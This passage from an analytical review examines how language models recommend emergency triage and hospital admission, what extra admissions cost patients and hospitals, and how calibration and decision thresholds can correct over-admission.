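GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they could reason first, but their thresholds barely moved with little or no reasoning. The Claude models shifted in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Overall, these results are much better than those of the four older models in the diabetes experiment, which seldom responded correctly to both the size and the direction of the costs.

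Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's undertriage came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Lowering the threshold for referral usually adds some false alarms, so catching more emergencies without adding any suggests that GPT-5-mini's earlier decisions were also inconsistent with its estimates. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's ranking would predict at the same rate of false alarms.

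The answer options may explain some of the remaining gap. ChatGPT Health could recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and did so for the asthma patient. Yamin and colleagues offered only yes or no, so every intermediate case had to become one or the other. They could not rerun the product because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

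The high AUROCs also deserve caution. All 64 emergencies are variants of four texts about two illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, and the 512 other cases come from 16 scenarios that include a sore throat and a growing mole. An AUROC of 0.95 means that a model nearly always rated the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis as more dangerous than problems like these. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline cases as emergencies, the AUROCs of the 18 configurations fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. The borderline cases are the most similar to difficult admission decisions, because the patients clearly need care but may not need it in a hospital.

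The procedure also depends on asking the model for the right number. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they undertriaged. Ratings that vary so little cannot be used to set a threshold. Yamin and colleagues got a usable ranking by asking how likely the patient was to need emergency care rather than how confident the model was in its answer.

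### Unneeded care, missed care and changes of wording

*Sense and Sensitivity*, by Gourabathina and colleagues, covers a much wider range of patients but only older models. Its cases include posts from a medical forum, messages from cancer patients, short clinical scenarios and exam questions. For each case, five models and a panel of ten physicians answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The majority answer of three physicians was the reference standard.

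The paper concludes that models recommend unneeded care more often than physicians do, but it shows the error rates only in a chart. For the question about visits, its accuracy figures allow an estimate. Always giving the more common answer would have been right in about 85% of cases, and in a collection made up largely of exam questions and clinical scenarios, that answer was almost certainly that the patient needed a visit. On that assumption, the approximate error rates are:

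| | Visit recommended when unneeded | Needed visit missed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 22% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 2% |

Only Llama erred like a strongly cautious model, missing very few needed visits but recommending a great many unneeded ones. DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma made many errors of both kinds, which a different threshold could not fix. GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors of each kind than the physicians, even though the comparison favours the physicians because each physician's answer helped decide the majority.

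Gourabathina and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases in four ways. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender matters medically. The other two made the patient sound more emphatic or less certain, often by adding a word or two such as "really" or "maybe". The researchers report that unneeded recommendations became more common after rewriting.

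Rewording a patient's message made models too cautious in one case and not cautious enough in another. One person described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message sounded less certain, all five models switched to recommending a test or referral, which the physicians considered unnecessary for either version. A cancer patient reported a week of painful, difficult swallowing. After a similar rewrite, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or tests, although the physicians wanted both.

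A rewrite might accidentally change the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Average accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. The physicians' stability is partly a result of selecting cases this way. The models' changes are still a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because a patient close to it could fall on either side depending on the wording.

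In cases where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender, but they had too few cases to rule one out.

### When the right answer is a question

A cautious recommendation can also be premature. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models messages that revealed a patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, advise self-care, or recommend a routine appointment or urgent care. The study ran every case twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows results for three of the models on 269 test messages.

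| | Care recommended too early or unnecessarily | Needed care missed | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, patient's words only | 43.1% | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with instruction | 56.9% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, patient's words only | 34.1% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with instruction | 48.0% | 4.8% | 13.7% |
| Gemini Pro, patient's words only | 6.5% | 78.8% | 45.1% |
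| Gemini Pro, with instruction | 14.6% | 63.7% | 37.3% |

One short instruction made all three models more likely to recommend care, so they missed fewer cases but made more unneeded recommendations. With the instruction, Gemini Pro still missed far more cases than the other two did without it.

The first column combines errors about patients who could have looked after themselves with errors about a larger group, patients about whom the model should have asked a question first. Even with the instruction, the 11 models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases that called for it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment straight away. In an emergency department, the equivalent would be recommending admission before a repeat blood test or an hour of treatment has shown whether the patient needs it.

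GPT-5.5 helped build these cases and also classified every model's replies, including its own. In a sample of 120, one human reviewer agreed with its classifications 95% of the time and another agreed 85% of the time. Hua and colleagues found no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models.

### From a finished case to a hospital bed

The writer of a case has already done much of the clinical work by choosing which facts to include. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, measured how much this helps models. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated patients on the Emergency Severity Index, first from complete records and then from nurse-patient conversations revealed in stages. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level by weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones.

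With complete records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower with conversations at every stage, and seeing more of the conversation did not help. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the ratings, but deleting later exchanges barely did. The researchers also let models and clinicians decide when they had heard enough to rate a patient. On 50 conversations, three emergency clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

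The models' ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3 even though the researchers had included similar numbers of patients at every level. The models therefore overrated the urgency of many minor cases and underrated the urgency of some critical ones. Language models generated most of the conversations from real records, but the same pattern appeared in 50 that clinicians wrote.

This weakness could matter more for disposition than for triage, because the decision to admit often depends on the patient's condition late in the visit. A man with pneumonia may arrive gasping and be comfortable two hours later. If a model relies mainly on the opening complaint, it will tend to recommend admitting him even after he has improved, and it may miss a patient who arrived with a minor complaint and then got worse. Srirag and colleagues tested only urgency, so nobody has shown that the same failure causes over-admission.

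A hospital cannot assume that a model will avoid over-admitting patients because it did well on written cases. GPT-4o recommended fewer unneeded visits than the physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*, but when given the most information, it would have admitted 38 of the 48 respiratory patients whom doctors in Türkiye sent home. The two tasks differ in almost every respect, including how ill the patients were, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

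Yamin and colleagues' procedure would also work on hospital records. A researcher would ask the same model for each patient's probability of needing admission and, separately, for a recommendation. If the model ranked patients well but recommended admission at a very low probability, its threshold would be too low, and stating a cost ratio might correct it. If it gave similar probabilities to patients who were admitted and patients who went home, changing the threshold would not help. None of the hospital-record tests described earlier compared probabilities with recommendations, so it is unknown how much of the over-admission in San Francisco or Türkiye came from a low threshold and how much from poor ranking.

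## What extra admissions cost and what patients gain from them

Researchers could measure what a language model's over-admissions cost by giving the model to some emergency doctors and not to others, then comparing admissions, bed-days and spending between the two groups. There is no known study of this kind. None of the 46 papers that Srirag and colleagues surveyed reported clinical use in an emergency department, and almost all the results came from past records or simulations. Saban and colleagues had patients talk to ChatGPT-4 during real visits, but its advice did not affect their care.

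Some departments use AI, but the published figures concern speed, and a faster admission can still be unneeded. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes Shaked, a system that has suggested diagnoses and treatments at a hospital in Haifa, Israel, for six months. Its developers say it has cut an hour from the time needed to admit a patient and 25 minutes from the wait for a specialist. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reports on AI scribes, which draft the doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Across more than 198,000 emergency encounters, doctors using them spent 1.6 minutes less on each note but were no more productive per hour.

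A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked patient outcomes, but in Kenyan clinics rather than an emergency department. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial did not test advice about whether to admit patients to hospital.

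The best evidence on extra admissions therefore comes from doctors, some of whom admit far more patients than their colleagues do.

### Cautious and sparing doctors in the same department

We learn little about the benefit of admission by comparing admitted patients with discharged ones, because doctors admit the sicker patients. Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, compared doctors instead. Emergency patients rarely choose their doctor. If two doctors in the same department see similar patients but one admits many more, any benefit from the extra admissions should appear in the health of all that doctor's patients, including those sent home.

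The study covers 2,137,681 visits between 2011 and 2019 to 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). All the patients had chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain. Coussens and Ly adjusted the admission rates of 2,098 doctors for the department, the time of the visit, the treatment room, and the patient's age, sex and triage level. They found no relationship between doctors' admission rates and how many existing illnesses their patients had. They counted observation stays and transfers as admissions, but counting observation stays as discharges did not change the results.

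The table compares doctors at the 10th and 90th percentiles of admission rates for chest pain.

| | Low-admitting doctors | High-admitting doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 32.6% | 56.6% |
| Admitted patients who left within 24 hours | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Scans and X-rays per visit | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Laboratory tests per visit | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Days in hospital or emergency department over 30 days | 1.54 | 1.96 |

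UCLA Health's *Emergency department physicians vary widely in their likelihood of hospitalizing a patient*, a press release about the study, says that patients of high-admitting doctors are almost twice as likely to be admitted. The ratio is 1.7 for chest pain and 1.5 for shortness of breath (58.2% versus 39.1% admitted).

Patients of high-admitting doctors were no less likely to die within 30 days, and the result was much the same at one week, two weeks, 90 days and a year. Coussens and Ly therefore found that a doctor's general readiness to admit made no detectable difference to deaths among that doctor's patients. The title of Ostfeld-Johns's summary of the study, *Equivalent mortality regardless of decision to admit versus not to admit*, is misleading because Coussens and Ly did not find that admitted and discharged patients died at the same rate.

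Low-admitting doctors' patients spent about 0.4 fewer days in hospital over the following month, which suggests that the doctors were not just postponing admissions their patients needed. If they had been, the patients would have come back and spent as long in hospital in the end.

### What happened to the extra patients

For every 100 chest pain patients, high-admitting doctors admitted 24 more than low-admitting doctors did. Judging by the short-stay figures, nine or ten of those 24 left within a day and the rest stayed longer. Ostfeld-Johns notes that ward doctors compensate for differences between emergency doctors by screening admissions and adjusting how long patients stay. Even so, they evidently didn't send most of the extra patients home within a day, so a hospital shouldn't assume that they would quickly reverse a model's over-admissions.

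A short admission can still be useful. A patient with chest pain may need several hours of monitoring and a repeat blood test to rule out a heart attack, and going home the next morning means the plan worked. But if high-admitting doctors were catching dangerous illness that their colleagues missed, their patients should have at least slightly lower death rates.

Deaths are an insensitive measure, however, and even data from two million visits could miss a small benefit. Judging from the number of visits, the death rates, the spread between doctors and the reported correlations, the data could not exclude one death prevented for every 200 or so extra admissions for chest pain or shortness of breath. Each extra chest pain admission added about 1.75 days in hospital (0.42 days divided by 0.24 admissions), so 200 of them would take about 350 days, which many hospitals would accept to prevent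 one death. But the best estimates of the benefit are much closer to zero, and for abdominal pain the patients of high-admitting doctors died very slightly more often.

The study also measured only deaths, tests and time in hospital. Coussens and Ly acknowledge that admission might reassure patients or spare them nonfatal illness. They also cite research describing the disruption of a hospital stay as traumatic, and admission might expose patients to infections. The death rate could stay the same even if treatment saved some patients and the stay harmed others.

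### Why some doctors admit more

Coussens and Ly suggest several reasons for the variation but cannot separate them with their data. Some doctors may be better at telling serious illness from minor illness, and so need fewer tests and admissions. Others may tolerate uncertainty less well. Doctors may also agree on a patient's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies admission. A model can likewise over-admit because it ranks patients' risk poorly or because its threshold for admission is low.

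Doctors who admitted many patients with chest pain usually also admitted many with shortness of breath (a correlation of 0.73). They ordered more tests too, so the doctors who admitted fewer patients were not compensating with more testing.

Differences between doctors explained 9.3% of the variation in admission for chest pain, compared with 4.4% for the Emergency Severity Index. For abdominal pain, the shares were 3.0% and 3.9%. Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs Study* describes research that also found meaningful differences between emergency doctors treating patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, so the variation is not limited to veterans.

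The death rates may not apply as readily outside the VA. The VA patients were 63 years old on average, and over 90% were men. Their doctors had access to detailed medical histories, which could make discharge safer than it would be for a patient whose history is unknown. Fewer of the doctors had trained in emergency medicine than is usual elsewhere.

A language model could also admit different extra patients than a cautious doctor would. GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt recommended admission for 65% of patients at a hospital where doctors admitted 24%, a much larger gap than the one between high-admitting and low-admitting VA doctors. It must therefore have included many patients whom neither the treating doctors nor the resident would have admitted. Those patients were probably at lower risk and had less to gain from admission. Coussens and Ly also caution that their results do not show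 whether it would be safe to make high-admitting doctors admit less.

### Older patients who could go either way

*Revisits, Readmission, and Mortality From Emergency Department Admissions for Older Adults* covers patients who could reasonably be either admitted or discharged. It includes 3,591 visits by people aged 65 and over to one hospital in the US Midwest between 2014 and 2018. They had fallen, fainted or become weak, or had a urinary infection, pneumonia or a skin infection. The researchers excluded patients who obviously needed admission, such as those with very low blood pressure or a broken hip. Doctors admitted 39% of the rest.

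The researchers compared outcomes for admitted and discharged patients over the 30 days after they left the hospital or the emergency department. They adjusted for age, existing illnesses, vital signs and "health state", a statistical estimate of how ill each patient was. The differences below are in percentage points, and a positive number means the outcome was more common after admission.

| Outcome within 30 days | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
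|---|---|---|
| Return to the emergency department | −5.2 | −6.4 |
| Hospital readmission | +14.8 | +5.8 |
| Death | +3.8 | +1.0 |

After adjustment, 100 admissions would mean about six fewer patients returning to the emergency department, six more going back into hospital, and one more death. The researchers conclude that admission may not be the safe option for these patients.

The extra death is the least secure of the three results. Adjustment removed nearly three quarters of the original difference, which shows how much sicker the admitted patients were. If they were even slightly sicker in ways the records didn't capture, the remaining one-point increase could disappear or become a benefit. The method also produced an impossible result for patients with weakness, estimating that admission raised their risk of death by 58 percentage points. Of those 564 patients, doctors admitted 252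 and only 30 died in total, so at most 12% of the admitted patients can have died. The estimates for the whole sample are more plausible but come from the same method.

The comparison is also complicated because follow-up starts later for admitted patients. Their 30 days begin after treatment and exclude deaths on the ward, while a discharged patient's 30 days begin on the day of the emergency visit, when the illness is most unpredictable. Admitted patients may return less often partly because they spent their riskiest days in hospital.

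The VA study is better evidence about deaths because it does not depend on adjusting for differences between the patients doctors chose to admit and those they sent home. The study of older adults shows that counting only one kind of return can mislead, since admission looks helpful if a hospital counts only emergency revisits and harmful if it counts only readmissions.

The benefit of admission also depends on what care a patient could get without an inpatient bed. *Non-inpatient care settings may offer alternatives to inpatient beds for select patients* (Shroff, 2026) lists ambulatory treatment centres, observation units and advanced care at home. The studies reviewed in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results for support after discharge. Telephone calls from nurses did not reduce return visits or readmissions,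 so a hospital cannot rely on them to make a doubtful discharge safe. Structured remote appointments were associated with 31% lower odds of a return within a week.

### What this means for scoring a model against doctors

When a researcher scores a model against the treating doctor's decision, the score depends partly on how readily that doctor admits patients. Of 100 patients with chest pain, one doctor might admit 57, and another might admit only 33 of those 57. A model that admits all 57 agrees perfectly with the first doctor. Judged against the second, the same decisions over-admit 24 of the 67 patients that doctor would discharge, giving a specificity of 64%.

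VA doctors at the 90th percentile for admissions admitted about 1.3 times as many patients with chest pain as average, and 1.2 times as many with shortness of breath. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 predicted about 1.2 admissions for each actual one at Stanford, so their excess was no larger than a fairly cautious doctor's. GPT-4-turbo's ratio in San Francisco was 2.7, far outside that range. Its recommended admission rate was 41 percentage points above the doctors' actual rate, while high-admitting VA doctors were 12 points above average.

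Some admissions that are scored as correct were probably avoidable. In the VA, 19.4% of admitted patients left within 24 hours. At that rate, about 46 of the 238 patients admitted in the San Francisco sample would have gone home within a day. A model that recommended discharging all 46 would have been scored as missing 46 admissions, even though some of those recommendations might have been good. This matters most for models that recommend few admissions, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed 28% of the patients admitted at Stanford. It is not known how many of those misses were dangerous.

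Some discharges that count as correct were unsafe. Sossong and colleagues cite a programme that gave patients a structured follow-up visit after they left the emergency department. Of those who attended, staff sent 26% back to the department, and most of these were then admitted. The original discharges were not necessarily all wrong, since a patient can get worse after a sensible decision. But a model that had recommended admission for one of these patients would have been marked wrong.

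The two kinds of doubtful decision do not cancel out. Avoidable admissions make a model that admits few patients look more dangerous than it is, and unsafe discharges make a model that admits many look more wasteful than it is. Correcting for only one of these errors would favour the kind of model that error had made look worse.

Coussens and Ly's design could be adapted into a fairer test that needs only past records. Researchers could ask a model about every patient and select those it recommends admitting. Some of these patients will have seen a high-admitting doctor and others a low-admitting one. If the model is good at identifying patients who benefit from admission, those who saw the high-admitting doctors should have done better. If they did no better, the model's agreement with cautious doctors would be little reason to follow its advice.

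### Who pays for the extra stay

Visits that end in admission account for two thirds of the cost of US emergency care, according to research from 2014 and 2016 cited in the study of older adults. If a quarter of visits end in admission, the average admitted visit costs six times as much as the average discharged one. An extra admission would usually cost less than the average admission, because the patient is less ill and needs less treatment.

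Who pays for an extra stay depends on the health system. For an inpatient stay, traditional Medicare generally pays the hospital a fixed amount based on the diagnosis, and the patient pays a deductible. Observation counts as outpatient care, even overnight in an ordinary ward bed, and the patient pays a share of the cost of each service. Nights under observation also do not count towards the three inpatient days that traditional Medicare usually requires before it covers care in a skilled nursing facility. An older woman who spends two nights under observation after a fall may therefore have to pay for her own rehabilitation. In England, National Health Service patients normally pay nothing for either kind of stay. An unneeded stay there uses public money and a bed that someone else may be waiting for.

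These rules affect who has a reason to correct a model that over-admits. A hospital that receives a fixed payment may profit from a short, simple stay if the bed would otherwise be empty, while the insurer and the patient bear the cost. A hospital on a fixed annual budget gains nothing from the same stay. AI scribes are a small example of software that brings in revenue. TechTarget reports that doctors who used them billed for 5.8% more work than those who did not, or about $3,044 more a year per doctor. Those results do not come from emergency departments, and higher billing does not prove that the care was unneeded. But a hospital that judges a model by its accounts could mistake over-admission for success.

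When the wards are full, extra admissions make other patients wait longer. If a typical patient uses a treatment bed for four hours, an extra patient who boards in the emergency department for a full day takes up bed time that six others could have used. Those patients start their tests later, and one of them may have the serious illness that a cautious policy is meant to catch.

Coussens and Ly's comparison between doctors would largely miss this harm. Doctors in a department share the same beds, so if one doctor's admissions fill the wards, colleagues' patients wait too. Delays that hurt everyone equally cannot appear as a difference between doctors. Extra admissions could therefore harm patients across the department, even though the study found no effect on deaths among the admitting doctors' own patients.

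### An illustration in bed-days

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the formula

extra bed-days = extra admissions recommended × share that doctors follow × length of stay

In San Francisco, GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt made 338 more over-admissions per 1,000 visits than the resident did. If doctors followed 10% of those extra recommendations, they would admit about 34 more patients per 1,000 visits, a 14% rise from the 238 they already admitted. If each extra patient stayed 1.75 days, the VA figure for chest pain, these admissions would use about 59 days of hospital care.

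| Share followed | Extra admissions per 1,000 visits | Rise in admissions | Extra hospital days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 17 | 7% | 30 |
| 10% | 34 | 14% | 59 |
| 25% | 85 | 36% | 148 |
| 50% | 169 | 71% | 296 |

A department with 200 visits a day reaches 1,000 visits in five days. If doctors followed 10% of the recommendations, about 12 more patients would be in the hospital at any time. A hospital with empty beds could take them, but in a full hospital they might occupy 12 treatment spaces in the emergency department.

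The length of stay matters as much as the share followed. Hospital stays averaged 2.8 days in one programme that Sossong and colleagues reviewed, and at that length the same 34 admissions would use about 95 bed-days. The choice of baseline has a smaller effect. GPT-4-turbo made 417 over-admissions when compared with the treating doctors instead of the resident, and using that count would raise every extra-admission and bed-day figure in the table by about a quarter.

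Admission might save some bed-days later by preventing returns. The 1.75-day figure already includes any such saving, because it covers all hospital time over 30 days, including return visits. The 2.8-day figure does not include returns. A generous estimate would assume that 29% of the extra patients would otherwise have come back, the return rate in Türkiye among patients whom GPT-4o would have kept in hospital. It would also assume that admission prevented every return and that each return would have meant another 2.8 days in hospital. Even then, admission would save 28 of the 95 days. The results for older adults suggest a much smaller saving, if any. Among 34 extra admissions, about two fewer patients would return to the emergency department and about two more would go back into hospital.

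A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, could add far fewer admissions. In Thessaloniki, it over-admitted about 170 per 1,000 patients. If doctors followed 10% of these extra recommendations to admit, admissions would rise by about 6%.

Counting only bed-days can also make a dangerous model look efficient. Per 1,000 patients in Thessaloniki, GPT-5 Instant over-admitted about 110 but would have sent home at least 210 whom doctors admitted. If doctors followed its advice for 10% of each group, they would admit 11 more patients and discharge at least 21 whom they would otherwise have admitted. The hospital would record at least ten fewer admissions, even if some of the patients sent home were seriously ill.

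## Correcting the predictions: calibration, thresholds, examples and local rules

A hospital can often improve a model's admission advice without retraining the model, but the right change depends on what is wrong. If the model's probabilities are too high, the hospital can adjust them to match how often its doctors admit such patients. If the probabilities are accurate but the model recommends admission at too low a probability, the hospital can raise the decision threshold. Neither change helps if the model gives similar probabilities to patients who need a bed and patients who do not. In that case, the hospital needs a better way to rank them.

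### Getting a probability from the model

Both of the simpler changes need a probability, which a bare "admit" does not provide. In the test by Williams and colleagues, which used a plain prompt, doctors had admitted 237 of the 805 patients for whom GPT-4-turbo answered "admit" and one of the 195 for whom it answered "discharge". A hospital could use these counts to translate "admit" into a 29% chance of admission and "discharge" into 0.5%. Both figures would be right on average, but because all 805 patients would have the same 29%, no threshold could separate the 237 whom doctors had admitted from the other 568. The hospital would still admit all 805 with a threshold of 1 in 11, and would send them all home with a threshold of 50%.

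The simplest solution is to ask the model for a number. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) prompted models for an answer and a whole-number confidence score in one fixed format, a method that works with any model that returns text. For admission, the prompt should ask how likely the patient is to need a bed, rather than how confident the model is in its answer.

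Researchers can also read a probability from the model's internal scores. Before writing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. If it gives "yes" 54%, "no" 6% and other words the remaining 40%, the probability of admission is 54 divided by 60 (the total for "yes" and "no"), or 90%. Lee and colleagues obtain MedJev's probabilities this way, without the model writing anything. Many models in everyday use do not make these scores available. The probabilities also need to be checked against real outcomes, because a 90% chance that the model will write "yes" is not necessarily a 90% chance that the hospital will admit the patient.

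A model's stated confidence can be far from its actual accuracy. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university hospital's emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models predicted the Emergency Severity Index level that the triage nurse had assigned and stated their confidence. Calibration errors ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, or about 10 to 36 percentage points, and most models were overconfident. With an error of 0.355, a model whose stated confidence averaged 90% might be right about 55% of the time.

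Overconfidence is different from over-admission, because a model can be too sure that a patient is a minor case or too sure that the patient is seriously ill. The question in the German study closest to disposition was whether the patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice. Every model agreed poorly with the nurses on this, with a kappa of 0.30 or less.

Benning and colleagues also found substantial variation in 23% of cases when they tested whether the models' answers were reproducible. If a model's probability for the same patient changes between queries, the corrected probability will change too. Averaging several answers would give a steadier figure. If a model will not state a probability, the share of its answers that are "admit" might serve as one, but some models repeat themselves too much for this to work well. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric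 triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 91.1% of cases got the same answer all three times, so most patients would have scored 0% or 100%. The researchers had set the chatbots to vary their answers little, and allowing more variation might have produced more scores in between.

### Matching the probabilities to local admissions

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, corrects a model's probabilities with two numbers:

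logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the model's probability and p′ is the corrected one. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number a moves every patient's probability up or down. The number b changes how far apart the probabilities are, and a value below 1 pulls extreme ones towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. The hospital finds a and b by running the model on past patients and fitting a logistic regression to what happened to them.

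As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. In *Provable Limits*, b was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, adjusts only b. It cannot correct over-admission at a threshold of 50%, because a probability of 50% stays at 50% and no patient moves from one side of the threshold to the other. When Lee and colleagues applied it to MedJev's choices among six dispositions, the calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.08, but accuracy did not change because every choice stayed the same.

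Sometimes a can be calculated without fitting anything. Suppose a researcher trains a model on a sample in which half of the patients were admitted, like the balanced sample in San Francisco, and then uses it at a hospital that admits 23.8%. The correction multiplies the odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (local admission odds ÷ sample admission odds)

If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.60, the model's odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The local odds are 0.238/0.762, or 0.312, and the odds in the balanced sample are 1, so the corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.312, or 0.47. This is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or about 0.32. The logistic formula gives the same result when b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 0.312, which is −1.16. The last column of the table shows the results if the imaginary model is also overconfident, with b equal to 0.5.

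| Model's probability | Base-rate correction only (a = −1.16, b = 1) | Overconfidence corrected too (a = −1.16, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 14% |
| 40% | 17% | 20% |
| 60% | 32% | 28% |
| 80% | 56% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% | 48% |

The base-rate correction assumes that only the proportion of patients admitted has changed, and that admitted and discharged patients still resemble their counterparts in the sample. This is reasonable for two samples from the same hospital, but not for a move from a city trauma centre to a rural department, where both groups may differ.

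With a general-purpose chatbot, nobody chose the admission rate in the training text or knows what rate its answers reflect, so the hospital has to estimate a and b from its own cases. It may not need many. With 50 labelled patients, Lee and colleagues cut MedJev's calibration error for in-hospital death from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200, the errors for the yes-or-no predictions, which included admission, ranged from 0.014 to 0.064.

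The correction has to be fitted to data from the task it will be used for. A temperature that Lee and colleagues fitted to medical exam questions raised the calibration error on a set of diagnostic cases from 0.071 to 0.112. A hospital that changes the model, the prompt or the time at which it asks for a prediction should therefore expect to refit a and b.

A low calibration error after the correction can be misleading. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), which concerns errors in computer programs, describes a case where Platt scaling reduced the error mainly by moving every prediction close to the base rate. In an emergency department, the equivalent model would predict about a 24% chance of admission for almost every patient. The spread of the corrected probabilities shows whether this has happened.

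### Choosing a threshold on reviewed cases

If the corrected probabilities are accurate, the threshold follows from the ratio of the harm of a missed admission to that of an unneeded one. If a missed admission is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11. A hospital can also choose the threshold from past cases without correcting the probabilities. Clinicians review a sample of visits and decide which patients needed admission. For each possible threshold, staff count the missed admissions, multiply that number by the harm ratio and add the number of unneeded admissions. They then choose the threshold with the lowest total. Review is better than using the recorded dispositions, because those depend partly on how readily each doctor admits.

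The table shows invented results for 200 reviewed visits, in which 48 patients needed admission.

| Threshold | Missed admissions | Unneeded admissions | Total harm at a ratio of 3 | Total harm at a ratio of 10 | Total harm at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 90 |
| 30% | 3 | 40 | 49 | 70 | 100 |
| 50% | 9 | 15 | 42 | 105 | 195 |

The best of these thresholds is 50% at a ratio of 3, 30% at a ratio of 10 and 20% at a ratio of 20. Each increase in the threshold reduces unneeded admissions but adds missed ones. No threshold gives one missed admission and 15 unneeded ones, because the model does not rank the patients well enough. Recalibrating first would not help either, because after the base-rate correction above, a threshold of 50% selects the same patients as a threshold of about 76% on the original probabilities.

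Two hundred visits are also too few to settle the choice between 20% and 30%, since the difference between one missed patient and three could easily be chance. Even a threshold that missed none of the 48 could have a true miss rate of about 6%. The hospital should check its chosen threshold on different cases.

A prompt can also move the threshold, but less predictably. Stricter wording reduced GPT-4-turbo's recommended admissions, but nobody could have set the size of the reduction in advance. When Yamin and colleagues stated a cost ratio, only some models responded accurately.

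The psychiatric triage study shows how much a better threshold can help when chatbots already rank cases well. In the study, 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned 112 written cases to four levels of urgency. Of their 786 incorrect ratings, 763 were too urgent. The researchers then reinterpreted each chatbot's answers without changing their order. For example, if most of the patients a chatbot assigned to be seen within a week were routine cases, they counted that answer as "routine".

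The researchers worked out these rules from one set of patient messages and tested them on a second set that described the same cases in different words. For the 13 chatbots still available, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none caught fewer emergencies. The chatbots had put the cases in roughly the right order but set the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places.

This correction was easier than it would be in an emergency department because the test used reworded versions of the cases used for fitting, and equal numbers of patients belonged at each level. The chatbots also had four possible answers, which gave three thresholds to adjust. A model that can only answer "admit" or "discharge" gives no threshold that can be adjusted, so a hospital that cannot get a probability would do better to ask for several grades of urgency than for a choice between those two answers.

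### Earlier patients and trained classifiers

Better ranking requires information that the model did not have or did not use, such as the outcomes of earlier patients at the same hospital. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches past records for patients similar to the new one and adds their records and outcomes to the prompt.

An early study, led by Benjamin Glicksberg at the New York hospital group Mount Sinai and published in 2024, used records of more than 864,000 visits to seven emergency departments. About 18.5% of the visits ended in admission. The researchers tested GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, alone and with various kinds of help. They compared it with an ensemble (a combination) of conventional models trained on local visits.

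| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.79 | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 with similar earlier patients | 0.82 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 with earlier patients and the conventional models' probabilities | 0.874 | 83.1% |
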